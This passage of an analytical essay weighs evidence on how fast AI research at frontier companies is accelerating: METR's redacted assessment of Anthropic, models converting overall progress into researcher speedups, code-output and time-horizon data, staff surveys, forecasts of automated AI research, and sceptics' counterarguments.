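Secrecy biases the evidence in the other direction, because a company has good reason to hide an improvement that competitors could copy. Google waited more than a year to announce its scheduling rule, and its 2026 update lists neural-network components and synthetic data among AlphaEvolve's uses without giving results for them. The finished improvements in the table concern code, debugging and chips. None is a new training algorithm or dataset, the kinds of improvement competitors could most easily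 use on their own machines.

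## Measurements of how fast whole AI companies are progressing

A list of announced improvements can't show how fast a company is progressing overall. The most thorough measurement so far of a company's total progress covers Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them separate metrics for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted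 access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges that overall progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

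*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, gives the AECI's recent trend as 29 points a year, so the rate before it doubled was about 15. If the AECI has the same scale as the ECI, on which tripling effective compute adds about 7 points, this doubling raised the annual growth in Anthropic's effective compute from about 11-fold to about 95-fold.

The estimate is fairly sensitive to METR's choices in analysing the data. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes the newest models hard to compare.

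A sudden jump can look like a faster trend when there are only a few models to plot. In 2026, Anthropic's largest models moved from the Opus family to the Mythos family. dprkay finds that a jump at that point, plus a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data well. The jump would be a one-off gain, so the lasting acceleration would be 1.63x rather than 1.9x. A jump with no change of slope fits the data on public models, but Mowshowitz notes that METR's data on unreleased models rules it out.

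### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. More training compute, more staff or a better training method can also make models improve faster. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that faster growth was not the cause.

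That rules out one alternative but does not establish the 80 percent figure. The reasons for that figure are redacted. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, so the 80 percent applies to the present pace, not the whole year.

Extra experimental compute may also explain part of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI makes researchers several times more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them several times more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting acceleration. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from 80 percent to 0.55 × 80 =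 44 percent, and extra experimental compute accounts for another 36 percent.

This assumes Anthropic could get the chips. If it could not, AI deserves more of the credit. AI could also be credited with both parts, since without it the company would have had less reason to buy the extra compute. But chips are an outside input, so the 44 percent figure is better for judging whether the acceleration sustains itself.

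Another explanation is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score in the industry began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, attributes that change almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to explain the first speedup, so the second may also be the result of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic.

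This is compatible with METR's view that other factors helped at first, but the two accounts differ on what has kept progress fast since then. OpenAI's trend stayed steep after its break without much help from agents, so Anthropic's might have done the same. More data should help decide between the two accounts. A new training method would raise the rate of progress once, whereas AI labour should keep raising it as the models improve, unless harder problems cancel the effect.

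Readers can't check most of this because the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that finding. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

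METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

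The inference starts from the definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Let $c$ be the yearly growth of training compute and $a$ the earlier growth of efficiency, both in doublings per year. If $c$ stays the same and the total doubles, the new growth rate of efficiency, $a'$, must satisfy

$$a' + c = 2(a + c), \qquad \frac{a'}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

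If efficiency and training compute used to grow equally fast, efficiency must now grow 3 times as fast as before. If efficiency used to grow twice as fast as compute, it must now grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Jared Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress would support a figure near the lower end.

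The next step is from efficiency to labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experimental compute have equal weight, so progress grows with the square root of each. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour has to do all the extra work. It must rise by a factor of 2² = 4 to 3² = 9. Other assumptions about the same step give very different results:

| Assumption about research | Labour speedup if efficiency grows 2x faster | Labour speedup if efficiency grows 3x faster |
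|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, experimental compute on its old trend (Cotra) | 4x | 9x |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5x | 7.4x |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 10x | 39x |
| Equal weights, experimental compute rises as much as labour | 2x | 3x |

If Tadepalli is right about how Anthropic responded to more productive researchers, the last row applies, and a much smaller labour speedup would be enough to double overall progress.

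Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses the speedup needed today is about 10x, with wide uncertainty.

This depends heavily on timing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year and now grows twice as fast. After three months, it is 1.32 times what it would have been on the old trend. If research effort has to rise in proportion to efficiency (an *r* of 1), keeping up the pace takes 1.32 times as much effort, and therefore 1.32², or about 1.7, times as much labour. The initial 4x becomes about 7x after three months and would reach 36x after a year. Cotra's 10x therefore fits only if AI became the main cause of the acceleration fairly recently, or if ideas are getting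 harder to find more slowly than assumed here.

The inference also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling and that the AECI rises by the same amount for each tripling of effective compute. The resulting speedup is serial, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, which would achieve more than having ten times as many researchers.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a labour speedup of about 5x would double overall progress. He believes the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that figure, which would mean that labour contributes little to progress compared with compute.

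### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic's output figures provide a check on these labour estimates that does not depend on the AECI. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

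The 80 percent figure is the share of code that Claude writes, and it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Total output would be five times higher if engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount, but it would be the same if Claude had only taken over 80 percent of what engineers used to write. The eightfold increase measures output, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

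Kwa (2026), a note that other METR staff partly dispute, converts the eightfold increase in code into an overall speedup for researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives √8, or about 2.8x. The result barely changes if coding and other work are harder to substitute for each other. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding, so eight times as much code would imply an even larger gain in productivity per hour of coding, and the hours saved would go to other work.

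The simplest reason the true speedup could be lower is that developers may write longer code when they use AI. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for completed tasks when they could use AI, though the sample was small and the estimate ranges from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code. Kwa also adjusts for AI helping less with high-stakes code and gets a speedup of 1.8x to 2.1x.

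When code takes less effort to produce, people also write things they would not otherwise have bothered with. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and code that redid all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such code may have some value, but much less per line than the code people used to write by hand. Allowing for these problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

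This is well below Cotra's 4x to 9x. With labour at a weight of 0.55, even a 2.8x speedup in labour makes research only 1.77x faster. If training compute used to account for half of all progress and is still growing at the same rate, overall progress becomes (1.77 + 1) / 2 = 1.39x faster. That is close to METR's figure of 1.4 with all developers' models, but well below 1.9.

At least three explanations could reconcile the two results. Anthropic may have added experimental compute, AI may also speed up work other than coding, or AI's help may have grown since the spring. Code per person was still rising quickly, from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter and 8 times in the second.

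OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reported in September that the company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI did not expect its overall progress to grow as fast as those measures.

### The August 2026 risk report

A doubling in the pace of AI progress matters for Anthropic's safety rules as well as for forecasts. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities advance at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

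In April 2026, Anthropic judged that it was "well short" of a sustained doubling in its rate of progress due to AI. In its public August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

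METR's point is fair. The public wording presented a close result as a clear no, but the interval around METR's own later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, more severely. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, partly because the company had treated a missing survey response as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had ignored the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. It still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was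 very low.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met it.

### Time horizons on tests and in real work

METR's time horizons measure the models themselves, so they can be compared across companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon at 50 percent success was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

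METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are hard to check.

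In a narrower test of research judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge model with access to the session's outcome rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's in 51 percent of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. Models are getting better at catching mistakes, but these results are weak evidence that they could direct research themselves.

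Horizons inside companies appear to be much shorter than benchmark-based estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, horizons derived from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, the ECI-based estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

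Part of the larger gap comes from the conversion. Naam's 26.7 hours is an estimate at 80 percent success, whereas METR measured 27 hours at 50 percent, and a model's horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. If the 80 percent horizon were a fifth of the 50 percent one, METR's result would correspond to about 5.4 hours at 80 percent, which is 27 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. An earlier conversion from ECI scores, in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, also gave a very high result, putting the 50 percent horizon of Mythos Preview at 87 hours. That is more than three times what METR measured for the best public models months later, though on different tasks.

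Naam responds to the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some internal tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly affect the horizon at 80 percent success. If 15 percent of requests could not succeed because of missing information or access, a model would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, so even an excellent model could have a very short horizon. The objection about Anthropic is hard to test because the company has not published comparable data, and Naam calls on it to do so.

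Even so, a roughly 30-fold gap is probably too large to be only an artefact. Real work involves unclear goals and unwritten knowledge, and benchmark designers remove much of both so that a program can score the result. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six models in November on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

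A large speedup is still possible when the horizon at 80 percent success is short. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a job that takes a person four hours, and the person spends 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the result. If the person does the job whenever the agent fails, it takes 0.25 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.25 hours on average, which is about 1.8 times as fast as without the agent. Naam's comparison is stronger evidence against forecasts of AI working alone on very long projects than against METR's estimate for Anthropic, where people still direct the work.

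### Dividing the total among kernels, data and algorithms

METR published no separate figures for individual stages of training or for the three levels. If METR counted the operations that Anthropic's chips performed, its finding about training compute means that better kernels cannot have caused the acceleration by allowing larger training runs. They could still have contributed by letting researchers run more experiments.

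The utilisation ceiling also suggests that kernels play a small role. Raising utilisation from 40 to 80 percent in one year, and using the whole gain for larger runs, would add about 4 points on the ECI, while Anthropic's models gained about 29 points on the AECI in a year.

Most of the remaining acceleration must then come from algorithmic efficiency, which includes better data. To separate the effect of better data from that of better training recipes, a company could repeat Patel and Han's comparison using its own recipes and datasets from different years. The comparison would have to include post-training, where much of the recent gain occurred, and test runs of more than one size.

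Companies have begun to publish figures that would help with other parts of the breakdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates compute. Regular figures on compute would show whether experimental compute rose as much as Tadepalli expects. The share of research done by AI is less useful because it does not show how much each piece of work contributed. For example, most of the progress could come from the 10 percent of experiments that an agent did not run.

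OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post with the same main title as the one from September, covers more of the research process. It tracks agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments, and the company's ECI scores. Over several years, such data could show whether more experiments lead to proportionally faster progress. To find out which level the progress came from, OpenAI would also have to record whether each successful experiment changed the code, the data or the algorithm, and how much compute the change saved in the final run.

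## Researchers' self-reports and forecasts

The quickest way to find out how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers, until companies have published such figures for several years. The best-known forecasts of automated AI research also use researchers' answers, so any errors carry over.

### What researchers report about their own speedup

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much output with the model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question.

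Those subtleties can change the answer a lot. Suppose a researcher does work in a 40-hour week that would take 160 hours by hand, an apparent speedup of 4x. If 100 of those 160 hours are for extra analyses that add little value and that she would never have done by hand, she could have produced nearly the same value in 60 hours by hand, so the speedup is 1.5x. Anthropic's wording was meant to exclude such extras, but respondents had to subtract them in their heads.

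Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt points out that "4x" could also mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, or as useful as having four times as many colleagues, which would help much less. Under the first meaning, Greenblatt guesses the figure is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. A 4x speedup in that sense would make algorithmic research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt would then expect AI to match human AI researchers in 2.5 years instead of five.

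In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR criticised that survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that people rarely answer such questions accurately. Polling 130 people helps with the small sample, but a larger sample can't remove an error that most respondents share. In its own survey in May, METR (2026) asked separately about working speed and the value of the work. It still considers surveys flawed, mainly because people struggle with complex quantitative questions.

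### METR's trials with developers

In 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), AI made them 19 percent slower, but they thought it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers knew their code well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they used tools from early 2025.

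METR then began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18 percent (a 1.22x speedup) for developers from the first trial and by 4 percent (1.04x) for new participants, but both intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

The second trial probably underestimates the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks where they most wanted its help. Developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

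The first trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, but it doesn't show how much to correct Anthropic's poll, because the tools, people and work were all different. The true speedup at Anthropic in March could plausibly have been anywhere from Greenblatt's 1.55x to somewhat below 4x.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60 percent or more chance that AI research will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He would consider the forecast met by an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* reviews the evidence behind this estimate. Clark argues from public results that AI can write code, tune models, optimise kernels and manage other AI systems, but he is less sure whether it can be creative.

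Clark's forecast depends on these separate skills adding up to a complete research process. One critic, Arun Rao, doubts that they will. He cites a test in which models had to recreate large programs. No model fully recreated any of them, although the best one got most of the parts right. Scarce compute and diminishing returns matter less to Clark's forecast, because a laboratory without people would fulfill it even if its progress were slow.

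The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on explicit models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's median date for when a company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Their simplest model assumes that the gain in coding speed, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the required speedup at 20x. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The date would be September 2027 with Anthropic's 4x and July 2028 with Greenblatt's 1.75x for engineering.

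The doubling time affects the date more. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain therefore grew 12-fold, from 25% to 300%, doubling about every two months. At that rate, the date would be May 2027. With a doubling time of ten months, it would be early 2030. Constant exaggeration wouldn't change the trend. If staff always report twice the true gain, the true gain also rose 12-fold. But if they exaggerated more as the models improved, the true gain grew more slowly than they reported.

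Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's November assessment of Anthropic as showing that AI makes progress 1.7x as fast as it used to be. This surprised them, because in August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup that large by November. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, all of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

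| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continuing |
| Extend staff-reported speedups exponentially | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own classification |
| Extend the rise in speedup per ECI point | December 2027 | Self-reports |
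| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year ago | July 2027 | All of the speedup being recent |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | A software explosion taking place |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match 1.7x | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

The dates are close together, but several of the methods rely on the same staff surveys or on METR's assessment, so they are not independent. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3x. If AI's share were still 80 percent, it would contribute about 1.2x, and the full model would give a later date. When a model assigned a result such a low probability, the model may be wrong, but there is also reason to doubt the result. These forecasts assume that the acceleration is real, comes mainly from AI and will last. Cotra similarly notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence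 within a year if the acceleration compounds.

In an August 2025 pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought post-training was the most likely part to accelerate and considered much faster growth in physical compute unlikely. With groups this small, a few different participants could have changed the medians considerably.

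### The sceptics' case

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to become central to its own development without causing explosive progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that explosive progress requires models that keep building their successors, larger gains from each new model, and no friction that uses up those gains. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions and progress to look closer to a straight line in hindsight.

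One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but a useful model has to be good at many things. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse elsewhere. The best researchers make many ideas work together. *PostTrainBench* did not test this skill because agents had to raise only one score.

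Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns, because they increasingly repeat one another's work. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, adds that AI can do little about shortages of resources or company politics. Companies may not be able to keep devoting the same share of their compute to research once they answer to stock-market investors. Lambert expects the cycle of designing and running experiments to become ten times faster soon, but he does not expect the same for forming hypotheses and building intuition. By Amdahl's law, if experiments take half of a researcher's time, a tenfold speedup in experiments makes the researcher only 1.8x as productive. Lambert's view is therefore compatible with a considerable speedup today, but he expects it to level off.

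People in the field disagree about how soon AI will make researchers ten times as productive. Lambert reproduces an AI-written summary of a podcast in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected this in about two years. Charlie O'Neill expected it to take five to ten years, because researchers still have to absorb the results and decide what to try next.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (September 2026) estimated that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Naam argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step. More training and longer thinking yield less and less, so steady progress takes exponentially more resources. Naam also cites a statement by Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. If so, some of AI's help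 only makes up for problems getting harder.

A follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026), reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. That is about 7 percent more experiments for each doubling of tokens. This comparison probably understates AI's contribution, because the experiments may have been larger or better chosen, and agents also use tokens for other work. More tokens also don't provide more chips to run experiments on, so the small increase in experiments may reflect scarce compute more than weak AI.

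Naam argues that even a billion agents would not solve this problem. In the experiments Naam reviews, running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. Naam expects a self-sustaining loop to need conceptual breakthroughs, and parallel agents look much less useful for those.

Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who found that research productivity rises 9 percent per ECI point, against a threshold of 15 percent. Naam used a separate model, but on Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a loop five times too weak would mean a gain of 3 percent per point, or a total speedup of about 1.6x over the same 16 points. A loop ten times too weak would mean about 1.3x. Greenblatt's 1.55x falls within this range, while Anthropic's 4x is far above it. The two sides would be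 much closer if they agreed on how much AI speeds up researchers.

METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, which is evidence against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration. Mowshowitz also emphasises that METR found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, if experimental compute grew no faster than before, AI would have to make researchers about 3.7x as fast to make overall progress 1.7x as fast. But Naam's main conclusion could still be right, because a company that keeps adding chips and staff can accelerate even if its loop is too weak to sustain itself.

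Anthropic's reply to the argument about research taste is that major ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that taste may be a skill that models acquire later than others. But rare ideas can account for a large part of the total gain, which weakens the first point. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

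Lambert would expect a less predictable kind of self-improvement if AI made fundamental breakthroughs that required imagination. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, but he considers mathematics an exception because current methods generalise less well in fields where answers are harder to check.

### How well past forecasts have done

In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

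| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
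| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and chose forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many of the misses probably share this cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes. Anyone who expected fast progress would have scored well, whatever their reasons.

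*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by August they put it at 70 to 90 percent. Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and to November 2027 by August. Repeated revisions in one direction can mean that a forecaster reacts too slowly to new evidence, though two revisions are not many.

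These records are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But the records are much less informative about a self-sustaining loop. The scored questions concerned test results and revenue during a period when companies were adding chips and staff quickly. A forecaster could do well on all of them by extending the right trend, whereas a loop would change the trend. No one has a record of forecasting such a loop, because one has never happened.

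Forecasters can say in advance which observations would change their minds. In METR's pilot, the experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance of a threefold acceleration, with medians of 20.5 and 18 percent, once they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach a month of full-time work around September 2027. But METR measured that horizon on tasks with checkable answers, not on open-ended projects.
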